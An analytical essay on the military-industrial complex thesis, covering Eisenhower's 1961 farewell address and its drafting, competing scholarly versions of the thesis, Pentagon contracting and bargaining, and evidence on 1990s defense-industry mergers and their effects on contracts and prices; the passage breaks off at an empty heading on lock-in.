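# The military-industrial complex thesis and defense contractors' influence on policy

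## What Eisenhower warned of in 1961 and what the thesis claims

The military-industrial complex means a country's armed services and the firms that supply them, seen as a joint interest that influences public policy. President Dwight D. Eisenhower made the phrase famous in his televised farewell address on January 17, 1961, three days before he left office. Historians, economists and activists have since developed the thesis that American defense policy serves, to some degree, the people who make their living from it. They disagree about how much it does, and about which depends on the other, the state or its contractors. The same question now arises about the companies that build the most capable AI models, because governments have begun to treat AI as a matter of national security.

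### The speech

Eisenhower's warning was more qualified than its fame suggests. According to the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he said that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War, and that civilian manufacturers switched to making weapons when they had to. The Cold War left no time for such improvisation, so the country had built a permanent arms industry alongside a defense establishment of three and a half million people. The country spent more each year on military security than the net income of all American corporations combined. He called the need for this "imperative", but he worried about the combined political influence of the military and the arms industry, and told the government to guard against their "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought".

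The end of that phrase matters. A general can sincerely want a better bomber, a company can want to sell it and a congressman can want the factory, and together they may push policy in a direction none of them planned. Evidence that nobody conspired therefore does not refute Eisenhower's claim. But the wording also makes the claim harder to test, since an investigator who cannot expect to find a memo that proves intent has to work out what the government would have done if the industry had been smaller. At a press conference soon afterwards, Eisenhower went further and spoke of an "insidious penetration of our own minds". *Beyond the Iron Triangle* (Salisbury, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the concept, sets this remark beside his insistence that the country needed the industry to protect its values.

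His second warning gets less attention. He said that research had become costly and the federal government was paying for a growing share of it, so contracts could replace curiosity and federal money could come to dominate the nation's scholars. He also warned of an "equal and opposite" danger that public policy might become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite".

Eisenhower's history was slightly oversimplified. Salisbury cites the economic historians Ben Baack and Edward Ray, who found that between 1880 and 1905 the Army's budget tripled and the Navy's grew eightfold. Much of the new money went to manufactured goods, above all warships, which gave shipyards and steelmakers an interest in naval policy well before the First World War. The Cold War added permanence, a far larger scale, and a research effort that drew in the universities.

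### Why a general gave it

Eisenhower had spent much of his presidency resisting requests for weapons. His military budgets still ran between $42 billion and $49 billion a year, three to four times the level of the brief demobilization after 1945. Critics nonetheless accused him of letting the Soviet Union pull ahead in missiles. Photographs from U-2 spy planes gave him good reason to doubt this "missile gap", which turned out not to exist.

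The fight over Nike Zeus, a missile meant to shoot down other missiles, shows the pressure Eisenhower faced. In 1959 Congress tried to appropriate $137 million for it, and he refused to pay for production before the development tests were complete. According to American Heritage's *Eisenhower's Farewell*, the lead contractor, Western Electric, and eight subcontractors then bought full-page newspaper advertisements showing where the money would go. Members of Congress from those districts began giving speeches about Soviet military superiority, but Eisenhower still refused.

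The military services lobbied too. Their chiefs were willing to take demands for money to Congress and even to the press, which angered and frustrated Eisenhower, according to an EBSCO reference article on the speech. In 1958 he proposed a reorganization that would put the services more firmly under the secretary of defense. The bill that reached the House kept a clause that let a service secretary or a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff bring recommendations to Congress on his own initiative, provided he told the secretary of defense first. In *Statement by the President on the Defense Reorganization Bill*, Eisenhower (1958) called this "legalized insubordination". A good part of the pressure he complained of came from military officers, which a study of contractors alone will miss.

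### How the phrase came about

Planning for the speech began on May 20, 1959, when Eisenhower told Malcolm Moos, a political scientist and his chief speechwriter, that he would like to give a ten-minute farewell to Congress and the public before leaving office. In *Eisenhower's farewell addresses*, Stephen Hess, who worked under Moos, prints the memo Moos wrote that day. He names Moos and the naval officer Ralph Williams as the main writers, with "massive additions and corrections" from the president's brother Milton.

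The arms industry does not seem to have been the subject at first. Five days after the talk with Moos, Eisenhower wrote to Milton about what the address should cover. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower's Early Plans for His Farewell Address (1959)* lists the themes as the economy, education, foreign affairs and the duties of citizens and government. The focus changed in the fall of 1960. Moos and Williams had been reading a congressional report that counted some 1,400 retired officers above the rank of major, including 261 generals and admirals, on the payrolls of the hundred largest defense contractors. Such hiring was already contentious in Congress, where a House amendment to deny contracts to any company that had hired a general within five years of his active duty lost by only 147 votes to 125, according to Time's contemporary report *Ringing the Brass*. On October 31, Williams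 wrote up his conversation with Moos as a memo of themes for the State of the Union message, the first of which was the country's permanent war-based industry.

Fifty years later Moos's son found 21 previously unknown drafts of the speech in a family boathouse in Minnesota, and press reports disagreed about what they showed. *Eisenhower's Farewell Notes Found In MN Cabin*, an Associated Press report carried by CBS News, says the phrase began as "war-based" industrial complex and became "military" in later drafts. In the Los Angeles Times' *Papers shed new light on Eisenhower's farewell address*, Valoise Armstrong, the archivist who processed the papers, rejects that account and says "military-industrial complex" was there "all along".

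The dates mostly remove the conflict. Williams used the words "war-based industrial complex" in his memo of October 31, which American Heritage quotes. The Eisenhower Presidential Library's guide to the papers, *Farewell Address*, dates the earliest text of the speech to about November 1960. Armstrong found "military" already in the first draft, so "war-based" belongs to the staff's notes rather than the speech. The drafts also suggest that Milton Eisenhower did far more than polish the speech, since he made wholesale changes to one version ten days before the broadcast.

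Historians dispute two other stories about adjectives dropped from the phrase. Schlesinger, in *Fifty Years of the Military-Industrial Complex ... Drafting Ike's Farewell*, writes that Moos used "military-industrial-scientific complex" until the president's science adviser objected, and that a later draft added "congressional" until Eisenhower decided against criticizing Congress. Popik, in *Military-Industrial Complex*, traces the phrase itself to a 1931 book on the Soviet five-year plan, where it meant a group of factories able to supply an army, and to a Milwaukee newspaper that applied it to the Pentagon a month before the speech.

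### Versions of the thesis

Eisenhower never defined the complex, and others gave the term their own meanings. During the Vietnam War, it came to mean whoever was profiting from the fighting. Defenders of the services have resented this ever since. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The "Military-Industrial Complex" Myth* (2004), for example, complains that commentators used the term for a purpose far from Eisenhower's. Among scholars, three versions of the thesis have mattered most, and they differ mainly over who is in charge.

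The sociologist C. Wright Mills anticipated Eisenhower's warning in *The Power Elite* (1956), which argued that the leaders of the big corporations, the armed services and the executive branch had come to form a single elite. In his account, they moved between one another's posts and shared a view of the world in which military danger was the basic fact. They decided questions of war and peace, while Congress bargained over smaller ones. If Mills was right, a large contractor has little need to lobby the government, because its directors' friends and former colleagues already run the government.

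In *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, argued that the state controlled the complex. He accepted that in Eisenhower's day it had been a loose set of firms, officers and politicians with common interests, but said that Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under President Kennedy, had since replaced that arrangement with a central management that ran the contractors from the Pentagon.

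Gordon Adams's *The Iron Triangle* (1981), a study of eight large contractors, gave the most concrete account. An iron triangle is the alliance of a government agency, the congressional committees that fund it and the industry that supplies it. Adams traced the campaign money, the Washington offices and the exchange of staff that held the alliance together. Nobody directs the alliance, but each party has something the other two want, and outsiders find it hard to be heard.

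These accounts lead to different expectations. If Mills is right, generals, executives and senior officials should seldom clash over anything large, which is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's quarrels with his own service chiefs. Melman's version implies that the Pentagon gets its way when it and a contractor disagree. If Adams is right, a weapon with support in the service, in Congress and in industry should survive a president who wants to stop it. Nike Zeus had strong support from its contractors and in Congress, but Eisenhower still kept it out of production. This shows that the triangle can lose, but it is little evidence of how often, since it is a single case under a president whose military reputation few politicians could match.

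Salisbury thinks the triangle is too rigid because it leaves out the universities and cannot show how power shifts among the parties from one decade to the next. She also argues that nobody designed the complex, citing its waste and its gaps in military capability. Her conclusion seems right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The waste does show that nobody designed the system to produce good defense at low cost. However, some of that waste is revenue for contractors, so somebody may have wanted it.

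### How the Pentagon buys

All of these arguments turn on the way the government buys weapons, which differs from an ordinary purchase in several respects.

The Defense Department usually deals with a prime contractor, or prime, which contracts directly with the government for a whole weapon system and hires subcontractors to make the parts. Western Electric was the prime for Nike Zeus. This arrangement spares the government from managing hundreds of suppliers and lets the prime decide where much of the work goes.

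The defense market is a monopsony, a market with a single buyer or one large enough to set the terms. An American company may not, for example, sell a nuclear submarine to anyone it likes. In textbook theory, a lone buyer can push prices down. The economist Walter Adams (no connection with *The Iron Triangle*) argued in 1968 that this advantage largely disappears in defense. In Salisbury's summary of his case, the state has no arsenals that can make modern weapons, faces a handful of powerful sellers, and has no competitive price to compare with their offers. Technical capability decides who wins contracts more than price does.

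Officials sometimes award a contract without competition, called a sole-source contract, because they judge that only one supplier can do the work. That judgment may be correct, but earlier choices may have driven the other suppliers out, and someone looking only at the contract cannot tell whether they did.

The type of contract determines who pays for unexpected costs. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed price whatever the costs turn out to be. Suppose a firm and the Pentagon expect an aircraft to cost $100 million to develop, plus $8 million in profit for the firm, but the actual cost is $150 million. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, the government pays $158 million and the firm still makes $8 million. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays $108 million and the firm loses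 $42 million.

Cost-plus and fixed-price contracts both have drawbacks. Cost-plus gives the firm little reason to economize and some reason to bid low and let the costs emerge later. A fixed price strongly encourages saving, but a firm building a new kind of weapon may refuse the risk, demand a high price for taking it, or ask for relief when losses mount. High costs on a new weapon are therefore weak evidence of undue influence, because an honest contractor working on a hard problem would run them up too.

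### Three claims, and what would count as evidence

People who say the military-industrial complex runs American policy may mean any of three things. The most modest claim is that contractors shape what the government buys and at what price. A stronger claim is that they raise total military spending. The strongest is that they shape strategy, including decisions to go to war. Writers often treat evidence for a weaker claim, such as an overpriced bomber, as evidence for a stronger one, such as that contractors influenced the decision to fight in Vietnam.

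In 1973 the political scientist Steven Rosen edited *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex*, a collection whose contributors asked what the theory predicted and looked for it in data. Rosen reduced the theory to a few propositions: groups with a stake in military spending hold powerful positions, they work together to keep spending high, they justify it by exaggerating foreign danger, and no opposing coalition can match them. These propositions were useful because each could be proved false. The contributors disagreed about whether the theory was right, and a chapter by Jerome Slater and Terry Nardin questioned whether the concept was clear enough to test.

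The useful evidence on purchases and prices comes from particular programs. The claim would gain support if the government kept buying a weapon after the service that used it had asked to stop, if contracts went to firms with well-placed friends over rivals with better designs, or if contractors earned more than civilian firms that took similar risks. It would lose support if awards followed the technical rankings or if officials canceled failing programs without much trouble. The main rival explanation is that advanced weapons are hard to build. They run late and over budget partly because nobody has built them before, so a fair test compares similarly novel projects under different political conditions.

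Total spending is a separate matter, because contractors compete with one another. A firm that lobbies successfully for its own missile may only take money from another firm's aircraft and leave the total unchanged. The second claim would be supported if spending stayed high when foreign threats receded, or rose when the industry was short of work, by more than wars and rival powers can explain. The early record is mixed. Contractors, especially aircraft makers, could not prevent the collapse in military orders between 1946 and 1948, and they suffered badly from it. Eisenhower cut the federal budget in his first three years as president, largely by holding down defense spending. But defense spending never fell close to its prewar level, which either the thesis or the Cold War could explain.

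Two of Rosen's contributors addressed this second claim. Stephen Cobb compared senators' votes on military and foreign policy with how much their states depended on defense spending. If defense money bought support for a hard line, senators from dependent states should have voted for one more often, but he found little connection. The result is limited because a senator can vote against a war and still fight to keep a shipyard open.

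Stanley Lieberson measured how much large corporations relied on military sales and found that most relied on them very little, which weakens the idea that American business as a whole needs a large arms budget. He explained high spending without assuming a ruling elite. He argued that contractors and the towns around them press hard for the programs that matter most to them, while everyone else loses only a little on each program and does not bother to resist. If he was right, the second claim could be true even though the country's most powerful companies had little stake in military spending.

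Fred Cook made the strongest claim, which was also the one most people had in mind in the 1960s. In his essay *The Warfare State* (1964), he argued that an economy tied to the military budget could keep that budget up only with "an ever-present menace". Salisbury objects that Cook implies a deliberate effort to keep war going. Cook's claim would be supported by records of officials choosing a doctrine, inflating a threat or going to war with the contractors' interests in view. Evidence that officials relied on advice contractors had paid for, and would have acted differently without it, would also support it. Profits made during a war are poor evidence, since arms makers profit from a war whoever started it. They may not prefer war to a long arms race, because fighting can shift money from new weapons toward fuel, ammunition and pay.

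A war that officials chose for their own reasons, while contractors were indifferent or opposed, would be evidence against the claim. So would a change of strategy that went ahead even though it ended large contractors' main programs. Cases in which everyone agreed are harder to interpret. If a defense secretary, an Air Force general and an aircraft executive all believe the country needs more bombers, the industry may have persuaded the secretary and the general, or all three may have read the same intelligence report. Only cases in which their interests conflicted can show who prevailed.

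## One buyer and few sellers: how concentration changes the bargain

The Pentagon and its contractors disagree most plainly over price. Both want the weapon built, but a higher price benefits the contractor at the Pentagon's expense. The price depends heavily on what each side gets if the deal fails. A buyer with a second good offer can refuse a high price, but a wave of mergers in the 1990s took away many of the Pentagon's second offers.

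### How few sellers are left

People usually describe the change by counting firms. According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of aerospace and defense primes fell from 51 to five during the 1990s. The five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The department took that count from a 2002 federal commission on the aerospace industry, and it also gave the number of American suppliers for each of the main kinds of weapon:

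| Weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the decline in the number of sellers had happened by 1998. Warships are the main exception, with five builders in that year and only two in 2020. The drop from two sellers to one usually matters most for the Pentagon's bargaining position, and by 2020 it had happened only in tracked combat vehicles, such as tanks.

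The fall from 51 to five is less exact than it sounds, because its size depends on how big a firm has to be to count. *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake* (Clark 2022), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, starts from 15 major primes and also ends at five. The figures by weapon need care too. For 2020 the department named only Boeing and Lockheed Martin as makers of launch vehicles, but those two had been selling launches through a joint venture since 2006, and SpaceX had begun to carry military satellites. The count of two sellers was about right, but the two were the joint venture and SpaceX, which the table leaves out.

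Not every firm that disappeared had competed with the firm that bought it. The National Interest's *If You Want to Fix Defense Contracting, Mergers Aren't the Problem* points out that General Motors, Ford and Goodyear, for example, sold their defense subsidiaries to the defense giants. If a carmaker sells its radar division to a company that makes no radars, the list of prime contractors gets shorter, but the Pentagon has as many radar makers to choose from as before. Such sales did leave the Pentagon with suppliers that depend on it more, because General Motors could survive without Army contracts and a company that makes little except weapons could not.

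Shares of spending give a better picture of concentration than counts of companies. The "eye chart" that Greenfield saw at nearly every defense conference she attended shows dozens of company names merging into a handful, but it leaves out new entrants and the growing share of money that goes to services. In *The Changing Shape of the Defense Industry and Implications for Defense Acquisitions*, Greenfield and Brady (2008) added up the Pentagon's contract awards for every year from 1958 to 2006. The four largest contractors took 18.5% of contract dollars in 1990, close to their average for the previous three decades. Their share rose to 28.1% by 1999 and peaked at 28.8% in 2002. The highest figure before the 1990s was 23.2%, in 1958.

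Over the same period, however, the market became less concentrated among the firms ranked fifth to fiftieth. The Pentagon buys from tens of thousands of companies, and most of them sell things that many others could supply. Concentration is a problem among the few largest firms, especially the makers of large weapons.

### What the Last Supper did

Most accounts of the mergers begin with a dinner in 1993, when Les Aspin, President Clinton's first secretary of defense, and his deputy William Perry hosted 20 to 25 heads of defense companies. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) retells the evening from the recollections of one guest, Norman Augustine of Martin Marietta, who named it the "Last Supper". Perry showed a graph of how many companies there were and how few the shrinking budget could support. He predicted that some would go out of business and encouraged the others to combine.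 He would not order any merger, but the Pentagon would pay some of the costs of restructuring. Because restructuring meant firing people, the policy became known as "payoffs for layoffs".

Within five years many of the largest firms had merged. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed and Martin Marietta combined in 1995. In 1997 Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought Hughes Aircraft and the defense business of Texas Instruments. In 1998 the government blocked the next big deal, a proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

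Mullins, who advised a deputy secretary of defense before moving to Vanderbilt University, thinks many people are wrong to blame the dinner for the industry's consolidation, though the order of events makes that view natural. She cites an estimate that the number of companies supplying the Pentagon in key sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, in the middle of President Reagan's military buildup. Lockheed and Martin Marietta both fought off takeovers in the 1980s, which left them with more debt and more dependent on defense. The military budget began to fall after 1985. In 1992 Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition under the first President Bush, told a group of executives that mergers were inevitable. Perry gave the same message at the dinner, but he also encouraged the mergers. Deals had begun by then, with Martin Marietta agreeing in November 1992 to buy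 General Electric's aerospace division.

Greenfield and Brady tested the question statistically. They tried to explain the top four firms' share of awards from 1962 to 2006 using the previous year's share, the defense budget, the number of mergers in the whole economy, a time trend, and a marker for 1993 to 1997, when the Pentagon was encouraging mergers. A falling budget and a rise in mergers across the economy were each weakly associated with higher concentration. The policy marker had no significant effect.

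That result is weaker evidence than it looks. The policy's estimated effect was 0.8 of a percentage point a year, which would build up to nearly two points over the five years, out of a total rise of about ten. The margin of error runs from a small fall to a rise of roughly six points. With only five policy years out of 45, the regression could hardly distinguish a large effect from none.

The same economists tried another method in *Competing Explanations of U.S. Defense Industry Consolidation in the 1990s* (Brady and Greenfield, 2009). They looked for structural breaks, the dates at which a data series abruptly changes its level or trend. If the dinner had caused the mergers, the defense figures should have diverged from the rest of the economy soon after 1993. The economists instead found breaks in the early 1980s and throughout the 1990s, roughly in step with the wider economy.

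Using a simpler method, Hensel (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Patterns in Defense Industry Consolidation*, similarly concluded that the general merger boom mattered much more than the end of the Cold War. Between 1992 and 2004, the number of defense mergers rose and fell with the number of mergers in the economy as a whole, with a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match. It also rose when the Pentagon had spent less on procurement the year before, and this link was about equally strong, with a correlation of −0.61. When mergers are measured by dollar value, the correlation is 0.94 with mergers in the whole economy and only −0.39 with procurement spending.

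The correlation of 0.94 is weak evidence, though, because it rests on thirteen years of data, and one unusual year can produce most of a correlation that short. In Hensel's figures, the value of mergers shot up in 2000, both in defense and in the economy at large, then collapsed in 2001. Greenfield and Brady, who used the same data provider, also noted that just over half of the defense deals had no recorded value.

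The industry would probably have shrunk without the dinner, but Perry's encouragement affected how fast it shrank and on what terms. Mullins herself concedes that it may have sped up the mergers and spared some of them a deserved antitrust challenge. The government was still partly responsible for the pressure on the industry, because it had decided to buy less. According to Hensel, procurement spending fell by 67% after inflation between 1985 and 1996. Brookings' *Merger Mania* reports that industry spokesmen at the time attributed the mergers both to a merger craze throughout American business and to too much capacity for the remaining orders.

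The companies benefited from the arrangement, though none of this looks much like contractors dictating to the state. By September 1996 the Pentagon had paid $179 million toward restructuring and calculated that it had saved $347 million, or $1.93 for each dollar spent. In several of the five mergers that auditors reviewed, the savings were much smaller than the companies had forecast. The Pentagon approved the payments for Lockheed Martin using a savings estimate that was less than half the original projection.

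### The bargain as a formula

A simple model shows why the loss of a rival should matter, and when it should not. Suppose one buyer and one seller bargain over a single weapon that is worth V to the buyer and costs the seller C to make. The buyer's fallback, b, is the net benefit of its next best choice, such as another firm's design or an upgrade of the weapon it already has. If it has no other choice worth making, b is zero. The seller's fallback, s, is the profit it could earn by using the same factory and engineers for something else.

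The seller will refuse any price below C + s, because it could do better elsewhere. The buyer will refuse any price above V − b for the same reason. The distance between those two limits, V − C − b − s, is the gain from making a deal. If it is negative, there is no deal. If it is positive, the two sides have to divide it. Call the buyer's portion β, a number between 0 and 1. Then

price = C + s + (1 − β)(V − C − b − s)

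The portion β is the buyer's bargaining weight. It reflects everything besides the fallbacks that helps either side, such as patience, skill or the threat to withhold later orders. This model is a version of the Nash bargaining solution.

The numbers in the following table are invented. V is 100 and C is 60 in every row.

| Situation | b | s | β | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival firm makes an offer | 25 | 0 | 0.5 | 67.5 |
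| The rival has gone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 80 |
| The rival has gone and the seller has other work | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 85 |
| The rival has gone but the buyer bargains harder | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 68 |

Before the merger, a rival offers an equally good weapon for 75, so the buyer could gain 25 by buying from the rival (b = 25). The buyer uses that offer to negotiate a price of 67.5 with the first firm and never buys from the rival. When the two firms merge, b falls to zero and the price rises to 80, although the weapon and the cost of making it haven't changed.

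Hughes and Raytheon competed for missile contracts until Raytheon bought Hughes in 1997. Hensel quotes a Pentagon acquisition chief who said that their rivalry had cut Hughes's original price by 70%. Some of that cut may have come about because missiles get cheaper to make as a factory produces more of them.

If the seller could earn 10 from other work, the price rises further, to 85. American contractors' alternatives mostly shrank, because they lost civilian business. Mullins reports that by 1985, after foreign competition and the end of a federal subsidy, 93% of the work in American shipyards was for the military. A yard in that position cannot easily refuse the Navy's work. Its fallback is still worth slightly more than zero, as Greenfield and Brady point out, because its owners can close it and invest their money in something else.

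So the Pentagon and its suppliers came to depend more on each other. The extreme case is a bilateral monopoly, a market with one buyer and one seller. By 2020, the market for tracked combat vehicles was close to this, with the US government as the main customer and General Dynamics as the only American prime contractor. When both sides have poor fallbacks, the price depends almost entirely on β.

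With β at 0.8, the price without a rival seller is 68, almost exactly what the weaker buyer paid when the seller had a rival. A strong enough buyer can therefore make up for the loss of competition. It also loses less from a merger. If β had been 0.8 all along, the price would have risen only from 63 to 68.

Companies that want to merge usually promise savings, and we can use the formula to estimate roughly how large those savings must be to keep the price from rising. The buyer receives a fraction β of any fall in cost. When β is one half, the merger in the example would have to cut the weapon's cost by 25, from 60 to 35, to return the price to its earlier level. When β is 0.8, a cut of 6.25 would be enough. An efficiency argument for a merger is therefore much more plausible when the buyer is already strong.

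A buyer can also spend money to keep an alternative supplier available. In May 1998, when the Navy was about to take bids for a new class of warship, the DD-21, Pentagon officials decided they could not afford to buy it without competition. Government Executive's *The End of Merger Mania* (1998) reports that the Navy postponed the deadline by a month while officials applied pressure. By June 18 there were two teams: Ingalls Shipbuilding with Raytheon, and Bath Iron Works with Lockheed Martin.

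Clark objects that this kind of competition takes time and money, though she does not deny that rivals bring prices down. When the Army reopened a truck contract in 2009, both the existing supplier and its challenger, Oshkosh, bid below the old price, and Oshkosh won with a bid reportedly 33% lower. But when only one company entered the contest for a new armored vehicle in 2019, the Army canceled the contest because it wanted more bidders, which Clark estimates delayed the program by at least two to three years. In the invented example, the rival saves the buyer 12.5, so it is worth keeping only if that costs less than 12.5.

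Her other main case fits her argument less well. The Air Force accepted Northrop Grumman as the only bidder for its new nuclear missile after Boeing withdrew. Clark thinks this probably saved at least a year and hundreds of millions of dollars. She also reports one explanation that Boeing withdrew because it depended for its rocket motors on a company that Northrop had bought in 2018. If that is right, the purchase helped remove the Air Force's other option, and the Air Force was making the best of the situation.

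The formula assumes that both sides know V and C, but a contractor usually knows its costs far better than the Pentagon does. It also describes a single agreed price, whereas nobody knows the final price of a cost-plus contract until the work is done. A merger might therefore change who pays when something goes wrong without changing the price.

### What the mergers did to contracts and costs

The most careful study of the mergers' effects is Carril and Duggan's *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (2020). The two Stanford economists sorted Pentagon records of 4.3 million contract actions between 1985 and 2001 into 97 markets, such as guided missiles, ships and research. They then asked whether the government bought differently where the mergers had most reduced the number of rivals.

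The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of all the firms' market shares. With shares in percentages, the index is close to zero in a market of many tiny firms and 10,000 in a monopoly. Two firms with 10% each add 100 apiece, or 200 together. If they merge, the new firm has 20% and adds 400, so the index rises by 200 points.

Simply comparing concentrated and unconcentrated markets would mislead. A firm that invents a better way to build radars may win most of the market, and the Pentagon may then stop seeking other bids because no other firm can match it. Concentration and uncompeted contracts would rise together, though neither had caused the other. Carril and Duggan therefore needed changes in concentration that were unrelated to events within a particular market.

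Lockheed and Martin Marietta had different shares of different markets, so their merger could be expected to raise concentration more in some than in others. Martin Marietta had 20.7% of the market for guns and similar weapons before the merger, but Lockheed had almost none, so combining them could change little there. In guided missiles, Lockheed had 21.6% and Martin Marietta 4.9%, which implied a rise of about 210 points in the concentration index. Their shares of research and development were 10.6% and 9.0%, which implied a rise of about 190. The companies presumably did not merge because of any one of these markets, so the predicted rises can be treated rather like doses in an experiment. In the year after the merger, the index rose by about 400 points in missiles and 300 in research, but by only 60 in weapons.

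Contracts changed where mergers greatly increased concentration. When two firms with 10% of the market each merged, the share of spending awarded without competition or to a single bidder rose by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%, and the share spent on cost-plus contracts rose by 5 points, from an average of 15%. These are large effects for a merger between two mid-sized competitors. Over the same decade, the five biggest contractors' share of Pentagon contract spending rose from 21.7% to 31.3%.

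Companies may merge where they already expect easy contracts, so Carril and Duggan ran a placebo test using the proposed merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the government blocked. If such expectations were driving the result, uncompeted spending should have risen in the markets that this merger would have concentrated, but it did not. They also simulated many random mergers among large contractors and checked how often these produced results as strong as the real ones. This happened 4% of the time for competition and nearly 8% of the time for cost-plus contracts, so the evidence for the shift to cost-plus is somewhat weaker.

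Part of the effect on competition is mechanical, since two firms that would have bid against each other submit a single bid once they merge. The shift to cost-plus contracts is more informative about bargaining power. Carril and Duggan suggest that the merged firms may have had enough of it to make the government bear the risk of cost overruns.

Carril and Duggan found no significant increase in costs, though these changes should have raised them. Total spending in the more concentrated markets fell relative to the others, by about 9% for a merger of the size described above. The government also modified and terminated fewer contracts in those markets, which suggests that renegotiation added less to costs. They also followed 194 major weapon programs, some run by contractors that had merged and others by contractors that had not. After adjusting for differences between the programs, they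 found that mergers added between 1% and 2% to the estimated total cost, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Carril and Duggan's preferred explanation is the buyer's power, which the formula represents as a high β. The US government accounts for about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue. A company that overcharges such a customer this year puts its future contracts at risk, especially on famous programs that Congress watches. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the mutual dependence that the loss of civilian business produced. But Carril and Duggan inferred buyer power from the absence of a price rise rather than measuring it, so their explanation depends on the evidence that prices did not rise.

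That evidence has several gaps, some of which Carril and Duggan point out. Their contract records contain no quantities or unit prices, so a fall in spending could mean that the Pentagon paid less for each missile or that it bought fewer. They also could not observe quality, and a contractor with no rival may cut back on testing rather than charge more. The drop in modifications may partly result from the switch to cost-plus contracts, which let the two sides deal with surprises without writing a new agreement.

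The comparison of weapon programs has a different weakness. It sets each program's costs after a merger against its costs before. These programs already had a contractor by then, and in most cases the Pentagon was committed to that contractor. A merger should do most of its harm later, when the next aircraft or missile comes up for competition and there are fewer firms to bid. The data end in 2001, less than four years after the last of the big mergers took effect, and few new programs would have got far by then. Military spending also rose rapidly after 2001, and contractors with full order books have less reason to fear displeasing the Pentagon.

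The 1% to 2% estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 13%. In the invented example, the merger raised a strong buyer's price by 8%, from 63 to 68. Carril and Duggan could have missed an increase of that size, which would add more than $1 billion to the price of a program worth tens of billions.

Other studies of costs point the same way but are less reliable. Hensel examined 28 weapon programs whose main contractor had merged. Cost estimates fell significantly in about 40% of them and rose significantly in 14% to 21%, depending on when she assumed the merger took effect. But she did not compare these firms with firms that had not merged, and she measured the cost of whole programs, which can fall when the Pentagon orders fewer units even if each unit becomes more expensive. The Pentagon was cutting many orders in those years.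 GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998), a study by Congress's auditors, found no harm to military programs so far but warned that many mergers were too recent to have left much evidence.

The mergers' effect on contract terms is therefore well established. After them, the Pentagon bought more often without competition and carried more of the risk. Their effect on prices remains uncertain. The Pentagon may have avoided higher prices because it was a powerful customer, or it may have paid moderately higher prices that could not be detected in the available records. The Department of Defense accepts that studies have found no strong link between consolidation and program prices. It worries more about supply and innovation, because a sole supplier has little reason to try new ideas and the military has no other source if that supplier's factory stops.

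### Concentration and profits since the merger wave

The top firms' share of contract spending has fallen and then risen since the merger wave. Carril and Duggan put the five largest contractors' share at 23.8% in 2010 and 30.2% in 2016, nearly as high as in 2000. Clark gives a 2019 figure of 32% for the six largest, including the British company BAE Systems.

Competition for contracts has weakened slightly. The Department of Defense reports that it awarded 58.3% of contract dollars competitively in fiscal 2014 and 50.1% in fiscal 2020, when emergency pandemic spending also swelled the total. It projected 52% for 2021. For aircraft, ships, land vehicles and other major equipment, the rate has usually been between 15% and 40%. Some noncompetitive buying is unavoidable, because once a service has chosen an aircraft, it has to buy any more of them from the manufacturer.

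Hyatt (2023), a researcher at George Mason University, gives a more reassuring assessment in *Effective Competition and Market Concentration in the Defense Industrial Base*, which compares the Pentagon with all other federal agencies combined. For most of fiscal 2010 to 2019, the Pentagon's markets scored just below 1,500 on average on the Herfindahl index, and the antitrust guidelines he used treated anything under 1,500 as unconcentrated. The other agencies' markets scored about the same. The Pentagon awarded 37% to 56% of its money without competition, depending on the year, compared with 20% to 34% at the other agencies. But when it held a competition, it was less likely than they were to receive only one bid.

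Hyatt also found that the number of suppliers has shrunk outside defense as well. The Pentagon had contracts with 79,043 companies in fiscal 2010 and 51,099 in fiscal 2019, and the share of newcomers among them fell from 18% to 11%. That share fell at almost the same rate across the government as a whole. Mergers among the big prime contractors cannot explain a decline that broad. Paperwork and other barriers to entry may account for more of it, though Hyatt did not test this.

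Hyatt's averages are less reassuring about large weapons. They combine aircraft with medicines, consulting and computer services, and a broad category can look competitive even when each product in it has only one maker. Three companies may share the market for ships while the Navy can buy its submarines from only one or two of them. The average can then stay below 1,500 even though an officer buying a particular weapon faces a monopoly. Hyatt's results make it doubtful that concentration harms Pentagon purchasing in general, but they do not show whether it harms the programs with the most money and the fewest sellers.

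Profits would be a more direct test of who is winning the bargain, because the formula is about the gap between price and cost, but neither Carril and Duggan nor Hyatt measured them. A high margin would be evidence that the contractor has the stronger position, but a low one would not prove that the Pentagon does. A contractor without rivals may let its costs drift upward under cost-plus contracts instead of raising its fee, and so report an ordinary profit on an expensive weapon. A sole supplier can also lose heavily on a fixed-price contract if it misjudged the engineering.

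## After the first contract: lock-in, follow-on orders and rescues

Mergers reduce the number of firms that can bid for a weapon. But even a contest among many firms tends to leave the Pentagon with one supplier, because only the winner learns to build the weapon. The result is lock-in, where switching suppliers costs so much that the buyer stays with the current one. Lock-in can last for decades, and it gives the government reason both to keep the contractor in business and to resent its prices.

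### How a contest ends with one supplier
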